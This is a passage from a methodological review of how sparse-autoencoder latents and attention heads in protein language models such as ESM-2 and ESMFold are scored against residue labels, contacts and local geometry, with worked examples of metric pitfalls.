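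ESM-2 could depend heavily on stored patterns even if those patterns don't explain the drop between the two benchmarks. Harder proteins and the changed contact rule probably account for most of the drop, though nobody has separated the causes on these 29 proteins. Running Gremlin on both sets under one contact rule would help separate them. If Gremlin fell by 25 points and the Jacobian by 36, pretraining overlap and other differences between the methods would account for the remaining 11 points or so. Pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with the test proteins' relatives and one without, would better isolate the effect of overlap but require much more compute.

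The sample is also small. If precision varies between proteins with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 29 proteins has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. A fall of 30 points is far outside that margin, but small differences between models are within it. The 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 led the 650-million-parameter version by 2.8 points on the older benchmark and by 0.4 on the filtered set. Thorstenson takes the narrower lead as a sign that the larger model's advantage was partly memorisation, but a change of 2.4 points could easily be chance.

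### Concentrated and diffuse models

The best number of heads to average varies between models. Thorstenson tried to predict it from the share of proteins on which the model's top-ranked head is also the best head for that protein. He calls a model *concentrated* if this share is above 65% and *diffuse* if it is below 50%. In his account, one head is best for most proteins in a concentrated model, so averaging more than about three adds noise. In a diffuse model, different heads suit different proteins, and averaging seven to ten works best.

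| Model | Top head is also the protein's best | Best number of heads to average |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million | 69% | 3 |
| AMPLIFY, 350 million | 70% | 3 |
| ESM-2, 35 million | 82% | 7 |
| ESM-2, 150 million | 83% | 20 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion | 79% | About 10 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 45% | 7 to 10 |
| ESM-1b | 42% | 7 to 10 |
| ProtT5 | 27% | 7 to 10 |

Three of the five concentrated models in the table don't fit this account. The 35-million, 150-million and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2 all do best with many heads, but Thorstenson names only the 3-billion-parameter version as an exception. The pattern is weaker still on the filtered proteins, where averaging ten heads raised precision over the best single head by 11.6 points in the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and by only 0.8 points in ESM-1b, a diffuse model.

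Another possible explanation for a low share, simpler than specialisation, is that a few other heads are almost as good as the top-ranked head and narrowly beat it on many proteins. This may be true of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, whose top-ranked head is among the best three for 93% of proteins. It is safer to choose K directly, by trying several values on the labelled proteins set aside for selection.

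### Models that read in one direction

*Causal* language models predict each residue from the ones before it, and their attention heads can only look backwards along the chain. Thorstenson tested two of them, both from the ProGen2 family, and found little contact signal:

| P@L/2, long-range | ESM-2, 650 million | ProGen2-xlarge, 6.4 billion | ProGen2-large, 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.678 | 0.193 | 0.033 |
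| Average of ten heads | 0.762 | 0.112 | 0.023 |
| Jacobian from residue vectors | 0.732 | 0.056 | 0.013 |

The results for ProGen2-large come from a separate sample of 50 proteins. Its precision of 0.193 is still far above the base rate for long-range contacts, which is around 1% in proteins of this length, so the larger model does have some contact signal.

Thorstenson suggests that learning from both sides of a hidden residue encourages a model to represent pairs in its attention, but he warns that the evidence shows only an association. The two causal models belong to one family, and they differ from the others in training data and architecture as well as reading direction.

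An offset of one position might also lower the scores. At residue 94, a causal model predicts residue 95, so a head that uses a contact between 30 and 95 would place its weight in row 94 instead of row 95. The modified Jacobian has the same problem, because the model uses the vector at 94 to predict 95. Contacts tend to cluster, so many of the shifted pairs would still be contacts, and the offset could probably explain only part of the gap. Shifting the rows by one and rescoring would show how much the offset matters.

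## Scoring latents against labels on single residues

A latent has one value per residue, unlike an attention head, which links pairs of residues, so an evaluator can compare a latent directly with labels such as helix, buried or pocket. The main difficulty is the number of possible matches, since a dictionary has thousands of latents, a database has hundreds of labels, and a latent can count as active at any threshold. Some latents will match labels by chance, and the same match can look excellent or negligible depending on the metric.

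### From activations to a match

The usual procedure comes from InterPLM, the study by Simon and Zou:

1. Find each latent's highest activation over a large set of proteins and divide by it, so that every latent runs from 0 to 1.
2. Split the labelled proteins into a validation set and a test set.
3. On the validation set, turn each latent into an on/off signal at several thresholds, and compute its F1 with every label.
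4. Keep the threshold with the highest F1 for each pair of latent and label.
5. Score the chosen pairs on the test set.

Step 1 is necessary because training doesn't fix a latent's scale. Doubling a latent's activations and halving its column in the decoder leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Dividing by the maximum is simple, but a single odd protein can distort the result. If a latent reaches 20 in one protein and peaks at 4 in all the others, its normal peak becomes 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves it active in only one protein. A percentile is less sensitive to such outliers. Setlur and colleagues call a residue active if its activation is in the top fifth of the latent's non-zero values.

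The threshold can also change which label fits best. Suppose every helix has 15 residues, and a latent's activation is 0.9 on the first residue, 0.2 on the other 14, and zero outside helices. With a threshold of 0, its F1 is 1 for helices and 0.13 for helix starts. With a threshold of 0.5, the two scores swap. Published matches should therefore include the threshold.

Simon and Zou used 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, half for validation and half for testing, with thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. They scored 433 labels, or "concepts", each with more than 10 annotated segments or 1,500 residues in the validation set. Each layer has 10,240 latents, and so about 22 million combinations of latent, label and threshold. As with attention heads, the best of so many scores will be too high, especially for rare labels, so they counted a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 in both halves.

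Their split was random, however, so close relatives could end up in both halves. Splitting by sequence cluster avoids this.

### Counting residues or counting segments

Many latents are active on only a small part of an annotated region. One of Simon and Zou's latents is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. Its precision was perfect on the 45 such domains in the test set, but its recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. To avoid penalising latents like this one, they count precision per residue but recall per segment:

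precision = active residues with the label / all active residues

segment recall = labelled segments with at least one active residue / all labelled segments

The recombinase latent is active in every domain, so its recall rises from 0.011 to 1.0, and so does its F1.

The same choice matters for secondary structure. For example, a latent might be active on 10 residues, 9 of them in helices. The proteins have 120 helix residues in 8 helices, and the latent is active in 6 of the 8.

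| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall per residue | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/120 = 0.075 | 0.14 |
| Recall per segment | 9/10 = 0.90 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.82 |

The score of 0.14 is low because the latent marks few of the residues labeled as helix. Anyone who used it to annotate helices would miss more than 90% of those residues. The score of 0.82 is high because the latent is active in most helices and rarely outside them. It may mark one particular position within each helix. A paper that reports only the higher score should not describe the latent as locating helices from end to end.

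Segment recall also raises the score that a latent can get by chance. Suppose that helices cover 38% of residues and are 15 residues long, and that a latent is active on residues at random. If it is active on a share q of them, it touches a given helix with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁵:

| Share of residues active | Precision | F1, recall per residue | Segment recall | F1, recall per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
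| 1% | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

A random latent that is active on 10% of residues would pass the 0.5 cutoff for helices. This can't happen with a rare label, because a random latent's precision stays at the label's base rate. If the base rate is 1%, F1 can't exceed about 0.02 by chance, even if the latent is active in every segment. Most Swiss-Prot concepts are rare, so the problem mainly affects common labels such as helix, strand and exposed. For those labels, an evaluator should compare each latent with random activations of the same frequency.

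Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the segment-based F1 to two sizes of ESM-2. Of 476 concepts, 233 had a latent with F1 above 0.5 in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 95 in the 8-million-parameter one. The type of label made a large difference too:

| Type of label | Concepts | Matched, 3 billion | Matched, 8 million |
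|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 76.2% | 28.1% |
| Regions | 55 | 36.4% | 23.6% |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Short motifs | 37 | 13.5% | 8.1% |

Domains may be easier for the model to recognise, but the metric probably also favours them. A latent active three residues away from its usual position is still inside a 200-residue domain, but would often miss a five-residue motif.

These figures come from autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations. With a different autoencoder design, the small model had 72 matched concepts instead of 95, but only 287 matching latent-concept pairs instead of 844. Several latents can match the same concept, so the number of pairs partly measures duplication, and it is best to report both counts.

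The thresholds also differ between studies. *ProtSAE* (2025) follows Simon and Zou in scoring latents by F1, but takes the best of eight thresholds instead of five. Trying more thresholds tends to raise the best score, so papers should list the ones used.

### What the InterPLM scores show

Simon and Zou matched 2,548 latents to concepts in their best layer, but no more than 46 of the model's original units in any layer. Much of that gap exists because the dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the layer has units. They matched about 25% of the latents and 14% of the units. The range of concepts is better evidence that the latents are easier to interpret, because they covered 143 concepts while the original units covered 15.

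As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new latents matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched single amino-acid types. The concept matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training.

An F1 above 0.5 is still weak evidence of what a latent represents, because a latent with perfect recall needs a precision of only one-third to reach 0.5. Three latents in Simon and Zou's fourth layer match the barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, which carry nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. One has an F1 of 0.998 and is active on almost nothing else. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they are also active on other beta barrels. If its recall is perfect, the latent with 0.611 has a precision of only 0.44. "Beta barrel" would describe it better, but the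 procedure can only assign labels from its list.

### Probing many latents at once

A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of its inputs. A probe given all the latents can combine many that each cover a small part of a label.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for the InterProt project. They used the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and a standard dataset that labels each residue as helix, strand or other. No training protein shared more than about 25% sequence identity with any test protein, which makes the split much stricter than a random one. For each layer, they trained one probe on the latents and another on ESM-2's own vectors, then compared the two probes' accuracy.

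The latent probe did better in most layers. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the many latents that correspond to secondary structure. The latents contain no more information than the original vectors, since the autoencoder computes them from those vectors. But the autoencoder sets small values to zero, which a linear probe can't do by itself, and it gives the probe thousands of inputs instead of 1,280. A small neural network trained on the original vectors might do as well as the latent probe.

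The probe's weights also show which latents it relies on. In layer 16, the five latents with the largest weights for helix were active almost exclusively on helices. In layer 4, the top latent for helix detected proline, an amino acid that disrupts helices and often lies at their ends. The top layer-4 latent for the "other" class was active at the start of the chain, which is often disordered. Both correlations help the probe, but neither latent represents a kind of secondary structure. Adams and colleagues conclude that early layers have no general helix latent, which would explain why probes do worse on those layers.

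Ranking latents by their probe weights can mislead, because a latent with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one with large activations. Normalising the activations before fitting the probe removes this problem. When several latents are active on the same residues, the probe may also put most of the weight on one of them, so a small weight doesn't show that a latent is unrelated to the label.

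Adams and colleagues found many specialised helix latents, even in later layers. Some were active only at the beginning of a helix, some only on buried helices, and some only on helices of a certain length. Suppose a dictionary has 50 such latents, each active on a different 2% of helix residues and nowhere else. If recall is counted per residue, no single latent has an F1 above 0.04, but a probe that sums all 50 classifies every residue correctly.

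Measurements on Boltz-1, an open structure predictor similar to AlphaFold 3, show a milder version of this gap. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, compared the best single latent with a probe on the network's original vectors, using the same labels:

| F1 | Best single latent | Probe on the original vectors |
|---|---|---|
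| Helix | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Strand | 0.51 | 0.82 |

A probe on all 2,048 latents reached about 97% of the F1 of the probe on the original vectors. The dictionary had therefore kept most of the information about strands, but spread it over many latents. Someone who looked only at the best latent would have concluded that the network represents strands much less clearly than helices.

The source of the labels had an even larger effect. When Jedryszek and colleagues replaced DSSP labels with Swiss-Prot's secondary structure annotations, the probe's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.41 for helices and from 0.83 to 0.33 for strands. Swiss-Prot annotates secondary structure only where experiments have shown it, so most residues have no label, and the scoring treated them as negative. Of the supposed false positives for helix, 90% were helices according to DSSP on AlphaFold DB structures, compared with 36% of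 all unannotated residues. For strands, the figures were 61% and 10%. Labels computed from coordinates are therefore better for evaluating secondary structure than Swiss-Prot's helix and strand annotations.

### Predicting a latent from local geometry

Both a single-latent score and a probe need a list of labels, and a latent may track a shape that has no name. Setlur and colleagues avoided the list by testing whether the shape of the backbone predicts where a latent is active. They studied layers 2, 4 and 6 of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, with 10,240 latents in each. The structures came from AlphaFold DB, apart from a check on seven experimental ones. For each latent, they took these steps:

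1. Take up to 500 of the proteins in which the latent reaches its highest activations.
2. Label the residues in the top fifth of its non-zero activations as active. The negatives include residues with weaker activations as well as residues with none.
3. Describe the surroundings of each residue with 44 numbers, mostly computed from the Cα atoms in a 21-residue window centred on it.
4. Train a *boosted-tree classifier* to predict the active residues from these numbers. It consists of 80 small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it.
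5. Compute the classifier's PR-AUC and compare it with the scores on shuffled labels.

The 44 numbers, or descriptors, fall into a few groups:

| Descriptor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Curvature | How sharply the chain bends |
| Torsion | How the chain twists, as an angle over four consecutive Cα atoms |
| Planarity | How close the window comes to lying in a flat plane |
| End-to-end ratio | The distance between the window's ends, divided by the length of the chain between them |
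| Contact statistics | How many residues outside the window lie within 8 or 12 Å, and how far along the chain they are |
| Composition | The share of the window in each of five groups of amino acids, such as charged or aromatic |

Several descriptors appear more than once, for example as averages over the whole window, over each third of it, and over a narrower and a wider window.

The end-to-end ratio shows how such numbers separate shapes. A 21-residue window has 20 steps of 3.8 Å, for a chain length of 76 Å. In a straight alpha helix the ends are about 30 Å apart, a ratio of 0.40. A beta strand advances about 3.3 Å per residue, so a straight strand of the same length has a ratio of about 0.87. The classifier isn't given the categories "helix" and "strand", but it can find either shape with a single cutoff. It can also find shapes that DSSP doesn't name, such as a bent helix packed against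 a distant part of the chain.

To compare the results with chance, Setlur and colleagues shuffled the active labels within each protein 100 times, which randomized the positions of the active residues but kept their number the same. To correct for testing thousands of latents, they then used the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false positives among the latents called significant to 5%.

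| Layer | Significant latents | PR-AUC below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.38% | 95.15% | 3.27% | 1.58% |
| 4 | 92.79% | 81.72% | 12.24% | 6.05% |
| 6 | 94.49% | 91.86% | 6.51% | 1.63% |

The last three columns describe the significant latents, scored on 10,000 proteins kept out of training. In layer 4, about 9,500 latents were significant, but only about 575 of them had a PR-AUC above 0.6.

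Layer 4 has the largest number of well-predicted latents, but this may be because its autoencoder was the sparsest rather than because of ESM-2 itself. An average residue had 252 non-zero latents in layer 4, 335 in layer 2 and 726 in layer 6. Comparing layers fairly would require autoencoders with similar sparsity.

### Why a significant score can be a weak one

As with attention heads, a weak match can still be significant if there are enough residues.

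Suppose a latent's 500 proteins have 150,000 residues, and the latent is active on 1,500 of them, or 1%. Helices cover 40% of all residues and 60% of the active ones. A classifier that only recognises helices picks out 60,000 residues, of which 900 are active, so its precision is 0.015. Its PR-AUC is 0.6 × 0.015 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.013, only 0.003 above the base rate of 0.01.

After shuffling, about 600 active residues would fall in helices, with a standard deviation of about 19. The real count of 900 is about 16 standard deviations higher, so no shuffle will come close. The latent is clearly linked to helices, but 98.5% of the residues that the classifier picks out are inactive.

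The shuffling also makes significance somewhat too easy to reach. Active residues often come in runs, and neighbouring windows have similar geometry because they share most of their residues. Shuffling breaks up the runs. If the 1,500 active residues come in runs of 10, they amount to about 150 independent observations, and the 16 standard deviations shrink to about 5. That is still convincing, but a weaker relationship could drop below the cutoff. Shifting the pattern of labels along the chain, with the end wrapping round to the start, would keep the runs intact.

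With only 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value by the usual formula is 1/101, or about 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure lets the k best of 10,240 latents pass if the p-value of the k-th is at most 0.05 × k/10,240, so a latent with a p-value of 0.01 passes only if at least about a fifth of all latents do equally well. Most latents did, which made the cutoff so lenient that a latent could pass even if 3 of its 100 shuffles matched the real score. The procedure controls the overall share of false positives, but a "significant" result is not strong evidence about any particular latent. Setlur and colleagues suggest a test with finer resolution as future work.

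The main test keeps the trained classifier fixed while shuffling the labels, so it doesn't account for the classifier's ability to fit noise. Retraining the classifier on shuffled labels reduced the number of significant latents in layer 4 by only about 0.3%.

A low PR-AUC, however, doesn't prove that a latent is unrelated to structure. A latent might be active on every helix residue in its proteins, with small variations in strength unrelated to geometry. Only the top fifth of its activations count as active, so a classifier that identifies helix residues perfectly would have a precision of 0.20, and the latent would land in the lowest band of the table. Repeating the analysis with a lower threshold would reveal such cases.

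The 84% to 94% range shows that local geometry and latent activity are rarely independent, which is unsurprising because amino-acid sequence affects both. Only the latents with a high PR-AUC have a geometric description that would help predict where they are active.

### Testing the geometric descriptions further

Setlur and colleagues also applied their trained classifiers to proteins from NMPFams, a database of protein families found by sequencing environmental samples. Most of these proteins have no annotations. The median PR-AUC was above 0.5 for 169 latents in layer 2, 376 in layer 4 and 420 in layer 6. One latent that is active on twisted beta sheets scored 0.62 on Swiss-Prot proteins and averaged 0.73 on six NMPFams families. This suggests that some of the geometric descriptions hold outside the well-studied families, although the predicted structures of these proteins are less reliable.

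In another experiment, they set latents to zero and measured how ESM-2's predicted contacts changed. For one latent in layer 4, the most useful descriptor was the average sequence separation of residues within 12 Å. As they reduced the latent's activation in steps, this average changed roughly in proportion in the predicted contact map. The largest changes were in contacts between residues 13 to 48 positions apart. They repeated the test with 200 latents in 947 proteins, and the relevant descriptor often shifted more than it did for control latents that were active equally often. They call the experiment preliminary, but it connects the latents to the model's output, which no agreement score can do.

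### Latents that share a database label

Many latents match the same entry in InterPro, a resource that combines several databases of protein families and domains. Setlur and colleagues used geometry to test whether such latents are duplicates. For each latent, they listed how much the classifier relied on each descriptor. They called two latents distinguishable if the cosine similarity between their lists was below 0.5, where 1 means the same proportions and 0 means no descriptors in common.

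| Layer | InterPro labels shared by several latents | Distinguishable by geometry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 59.17% |
| 4 | 578 | 77.51% |
| 6 | 45 | 68.89% |

Four latents in layer 4, for example, all match the ATP-binding domain of histidine kinases and the protein HSP90. In one human protein with this domain, one latent is active on the two outer thirds of a helix-rich region, and another on its middle third. A third latent marks the segments that connect this region to the next group of helices, and a fourth marks that next group. When two of these latents were active on the same protein, they shared no active residues in 80.6% of comparisons. Segment recall would give all four credit for the entire domain, so it would not show that they mark different parts of it.

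The overlap between active residues is more convincing than the cosine similarity. The list of descriptors shows which ones the classifier relied on, but not whether it relied on high or low values, so a latent for sharply bent segments and one for straight segments could look identical because both depend on curvature. Conversely, because several descriptors measure nearly the same thing, two classifiers trained on the same latent might rely on different ones and make it look like two distinct latents. Training two classifiers on separate halves of one latent's proteins would show how low the similarity can fall when the latent is the same.

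### Choosing between the three designs

Each design supports a different kind of statement:

| Design | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One latent against one label | This latent marks this label, with the measured precision and recall | Whether another label would describe it better |
| A probe over many latents | The latents together contain the label | Whether any single latent represents it |
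| A classifier that predicts the latent from structure | Local structure predicts where the latent is active in the proteins tested | Whether it is active wherever that structure occurs |

The gap in the last row is easy to overlook. Adams and colleagues describe a latent that is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, and only marginally active on similar helices in other proteins. If the test set contains only beta-lactamases, a classifier might learn to identify that helix by its shape and reach a PR-AUC of 0.8. In a random sample of proteins, the same classifier would also pick out thousands of similar helices on which the latent is inactive, and its precision would fall sharply. Setlur and colleagues train on the proteins that activate each latent most and score the environmental proteins only where the latent is active. Their results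 show where a latent is active within a protein, but not why it is active in some proteins and inactive in others.

Adding random proteins to the test set would separate the two. If PR-AUC stays high, the latent probably tracks the shape itself. If it falls sharply, the latent also depends on something else, such as the protein's family. Adams and colleagues test for family dependence directly, calling a latent family-specific if its activation predicts membership of an InterPro family with an F1 above 0.7.

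The most informative way to test a claim about a particular latent, such as "this latent marks the start of helices", is to compare the latent directly with a label and report recall both per residue and per segment. A probe is better for testing whether a layer contains any information about secondary structure. Predicting the latent from structure is most useful for finding latents that follow a shape no database has named. Those latents still need a label and a direct score, because a biologist can't tell what the shape is from a list of 44 descriptor weights.

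## Scoring latents against spatial relations between residues

Suppose a latent is equally active on four cysteines that form two disulfide bonds. It marks every bonded residue correctly, but four cysteines can be paired in three ways, and the latent's activations would be the same for all three. If each pair is scored by multiplying the activations of its two residues, all six possible pairs get the same score. Only two of them are bonded, so the precision is 0.33.

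Larger groups make this worse. If a latent is active on 20 residues and each is in contact with four of the others, only 40 of the 190 pairs are contacts, or 21%. An evaluator therefore has to test something weaker than contact, such as clustering in space, or use latents that have one value per pair of residues.

### Testing whether active residues cluster

Simon and Zou test each latent for clustering in space and along the chain:

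1. Sample 100 Swiss-Prot proteins that have an AlphaFold structure and in which the latent's normalised activation exceeds 0.6. Skip the latent if fewer than 25 proteins qualify.
2. In each protein, find the residue with the highest activation.
3. Compute the mean activation of the residues within 6 Å of it, and separately of those within two positions of it in the chain.
4. Shuffle the activations within the protein five times, and average the same two means over the shuffles.
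5. Compare the real and shuffled means with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference across proteins is larger than chance would produce. Apply the Bonferroni correction.
6. Express each difference as *Cohen's d*, the average difference divided by its standard deviation.

Five shuffles are few, but the test's statistical power comes from the number of proteins. Noise in the shuffled means only makes the test harder to pass.

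A more serious problem, as with contact labels, is that neighbours in the chain are usually also close in space. For example, suppose two hypothetical latents in a 200-residue protein both peak at residue 50, in the middle of a helix. The three residues on either side lie within 6 Å of residue 50, as do residues 120 and 121 from elsewhere in the chain. Latent A is active on residues 47 to 53, and latent B on residues 50, 120 and 121.

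| Mean activation around residue 50 | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Within two positions | 1.00 | 0 |
| Within 6 Å | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Within 6 Å, after shuffling | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Within 6 Å and at least 6 positions away | 0 | 1.00 |

Latent A passes the spatial test more easily than latent B, although A's activations follow a stretch of the chain and give no information about the fold. Simon and Zou's website colours latents by the ratio of the spatial to the sequential effect size, which would separate these two. Excluding residues fewer than 6 positions away along the chain is cleaner and matches the usual rule for contacts.

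Even then, a latent can pass without tracking any relation between residues. Buried residues mostly have buried neighbours, so the activations of a latent for burial cluster densely in the core. Shuffling the activations only among equally buried residues would show whether they cluster more than burial alone explains.

### Superposing active regions from different proteins

Silberg and colleagues superpose a latent's active regions from different proteins to check whether the regions have similar shapes. According to Setlur and colleagues, the method compares 100-residue neighbourhoods from the proteins that activate the latent most, using the r.m.s.d. between matching atoms. It requires no contact labels and no name for the shape.

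Of 10,240 latents, 615 (6%) activated on residues with consistently similar surroundings in unannotated metagenomic proteins, which come from environmental samples. Silberg and colleagues used these latents to match at least 8,077 such proteins to characterised ones. Their pipeline also found at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by fold.

Related proteins superpose well almost everywhere, so a low r.m.s.d. may reflect shared ancestry. Two kinases will match around the residues that activate a latent and around most other residues in the same domain. Superposing neighbourhoods centred on other equivalent residues in the same proteins is a useful control. If the r.m.s.d. is 1.5 Å around the activating residues and 1.6 Å elsewhere, the latent probably responds only to the family. If the r.m.s.d. is 1.5 Å around the activating residues but 6 Å elsewhere,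 the similarity is specific to the activating region.

The size of the neighbourhood also limits what the test can show. If a latent is active on only two of the 100 residues, the other 98 determine most of the r.m.s.d. The method is therefore better for finding latents that mark a recurring domain or subdomain than for testing whether two particular residues touch.

### Whether contacts survive reconstruction

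An autoencoder's reconstruction can also replace the model's own vectors. If the model still predicts the same contacts, the latents together have kept the information needed to predict them.

Parsan and colleagues did this for the 8-million- and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2. They computed the Categorical Jacobian, which measures how mutating one residue changes the predictions at others, from both the original and the reconstructed vectors. They then scored long-range P@L/2 on 50 proteins from the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. Precision with the reconstructions closely followed precision with the original vectors, and the larger model did consistently better.

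They show these results as a scatter plot, without averages. The two scores could correlate closely even if precision fell a lot. For example, if three proteins score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with the original vectors and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with the reconstructions, the correlation is perfect, but precision has fallen by 30 points. The average loss is therefore more useful to report than the correlation.

The choice of layer also affects what the experiment shows. For the larger model, the autoencoder read layer 36, the last layer, after which the model turns each residue's vector into logits separately, with no further attention. The experiment therefore shows that the latents preserve the small changes that a mutation elsewhere has already caused in a residue's vector. Testing whether attention heads could still pick out contacts from the latents would require inserting the reconstruction at an earlier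 layer. Layer 18 would be suitable, since Parsan and colleagues also trained autoencoders on it.

They ran a similar test on ESMFold, which predicts structures from the vectors of the 3-billion-parameter model. ESMFold normally mixes the vectors from all layers, so they removed every layer except the last and then replaced that one with its reconstruction:

| Language-model input to ESMFold | R.m.s.d. from the experimental structure (Å) |
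|---|---|
| All layers | 3.1 ± 2.5 |
| Layer 36 only | 2.9 ± 2.1 |
| Reconstruction of layer 36 | 3.2 ± 2.6 |
| None | 15.1 ± 5.9 |

Layer 36 lowers the error by 12.2 Å compared with no language-model input, and its reconstruction lowers it by 11.9 Å, or 98% as much. But the test covers only 17 of 34 targets from the 2020 round of CASP. Parsan and colleagues left out proteins longer than 700 residues and those on which ESMFold's error exceeded 10 Å, so the result applies to proteins that ESMFold already folds reasonably well.

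The original layer and its reconstruction also gave different structures, despite their similar accuracy. The r.m.s.d. between the two sets of predictions was 3.1 ± 4.4 Å. Because an r.m.s.d. can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that a few proteins changed a great deal while most changed little.

Both experiments score the whole dictionary at once, so they can't link a contact to a particular latent. That requires changing the latent alone, as Setlur and colleagues did when they set latents to zero and checked how the predicted contacts changed. Parsan and colleagues similarly pushed a latent that tracks hydrophobicity in the negative direction, which increased the exposed surface of myoglobin in ESMFold's prediction by 31.5%, with an r.m.s.d. of 2.76 Å. This case study covered one protein and measured exposure rather than contacts.

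### Latents with one value per pair

ESMFold passes the language model's vectors through a *folding trunk* of 48 blocks. The trunk keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers for each residue and one of 128 for each pair of residues, and a final module turns both into coordinates. Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders on both sets of vectors at five depths. Each autoencoder for the pair vectors has 4,096 latents, at most 16 of which are active on any pair.

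A pair latent produces an L by L matrix, so an evaluator can score it like an attention head. Because sparse latents are zero on most pairs, precision and recall over the active pairs are better measures than P@L/2, which would fill any places left after the active pairs with pairs tied at zero.

Liu and colleagues don't report contact scores for individual pair latents. They measure how much the trunk's latents add to what a simple classifier can read from the language model:

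1. Sample 220 pairs from each protein for a relation such as contact, or 70 residues for a single-residue property such as burial.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the final-layer vectors of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2.
3. Fit another to the same vectors with the trunk latents appended.
4. Compare the two AUROCs on proteins kept out of training.
5. Repeat with the trunk latents shuffled between examples, to see how much the extra inputs change the score by chance.

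For relations, the regression needs inputs that describe a pair, so Liu and colleagues use a *pairwise probe*, whose input is

[sᵢ ; sⱼ ; sᵢ ⊙ sⱼ],

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two residues' vectors and ⊙ multiplies their matching entries. The first two parts can show that each residue is, say, hydrophobic. Only the product lets the score depend on how the two residues combine.

| Target | ESM-2 alone | With trunk latents | Gain |
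|---|---|---|---|
| Residue contact | 0.636 | 0.954 | +0.318 |
| Continuation of a ladder between strands | 0.644 | 0.853 | +0.209 |
| Parallel or antiparallel strands | 0.873 | 0.959 | +0.086 |
| Metal binding | 0.978 | 0.992 | +0.014 |
| Strand | 0.961 | 0.969 | +0.008 |
| Active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | +0.006 |
| Ligand binding | 0.923 | 0.924 | +0.001 |
| Burial | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

Shuffled latents changed the AUROC by at most 0.010. The gains for the three relations are clearly outside this range of chance, and the change for metal binding is just outside it. The AUROC for the other single-residue properties barely changed. Burial is the most informative of these because its AUROC was only 0.827, so a ceiling can't explain the lack of gain.

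Contacts are rare, so even with an AUROC of 0.954, many of the pairs predicted to be contacts can be false positives. If the scores of contacts and non-contacts followed normal distributions with equal variance, and 2% of pairs were contacts, a threshold that found half of the contacts would have a precision of about 0.54. For ESM-2 alone, the precision would be 0.03. The paper doesn't state its distance cutoff for contacts, which makes its results harder to compare with those of other studies.

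ESMFold's developers trained its folding trunk to predict structures, so the trunk's latents for contacts are also unsurprising. The low score for ESM-2 is more interesting.

### A weak model or a weak probe

The 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 has more information about contacts than Liu and colleagues' baseline AUROC of 0.636 suggests. Its contact head, which reads the attention maps, reached a P@L/2 of 0.87 on the proteins of Zhang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used only the residue vectors, so their baseline leaves out the attention maps, where contacts are easiest to find.

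The vectors must also contain much of this information. In the experiment by Parsan and colleagues, ESMFold predicted structures to within 2.9 Å on average from layer 36 alone, compared with 15.1 Å without any language-model vectors. Liu and colleagues probed the same layer, but their pairwise probe evidently can't extract the fold from these vectors as the trunk does.

One reason is that the probe multiplies each entry of sᵢ only by the same entry of sⱼ. Suppose there are four kinds of surface patch, A, B, C and D, each with its own entry in the vector, and that A fits only B while C fits only D. No two patches share an entry, so the products are zero for A–B, C–D, A–D and C–B, and each pair's score is just a score for the first residue plus a score for the second. The scores for A–B and C–D then add up to the same total as those for A–D and C–B, so the probe can't rank both true pairs above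 both false ones. A full bilinear readout could, because it multiplies every entry of sᵢ by every entry of sⱼ.

The amount of training data is probably another reason. Liu and colleagues also used the probe's inputs to predict the distance between two residues, with 60,000 pairs from 500 proteins. They scored it by R², the share of the variation in distance that the predictions explain:

| Input | R² on held-out proteins |
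|---|---|
| Pair latents, last trunk block | 0.69 |
| Original pair vectors, last trunk block | 0.67 |
| Sequence separation alone | 0.03 |
| ESM-2, 650 million, layer 24 | 0.00 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion, layer 36 | −0.11 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion, layer 24 | −0.20 |

A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average distance. Missing information alone would give a score near zero, so scores well below zero suggest that the regression overfitted the training proteins. The larger ESM-2 has 2,560 numbers per residue, which gives the probe 7,680 inputs, twice as many as the 650-million-parameter version does. It also has the lower R², although its attention maps predict contacts at least as well. Rao and colleagues' bilinear readout of ESM-1b also did badly when trained on few proteins.

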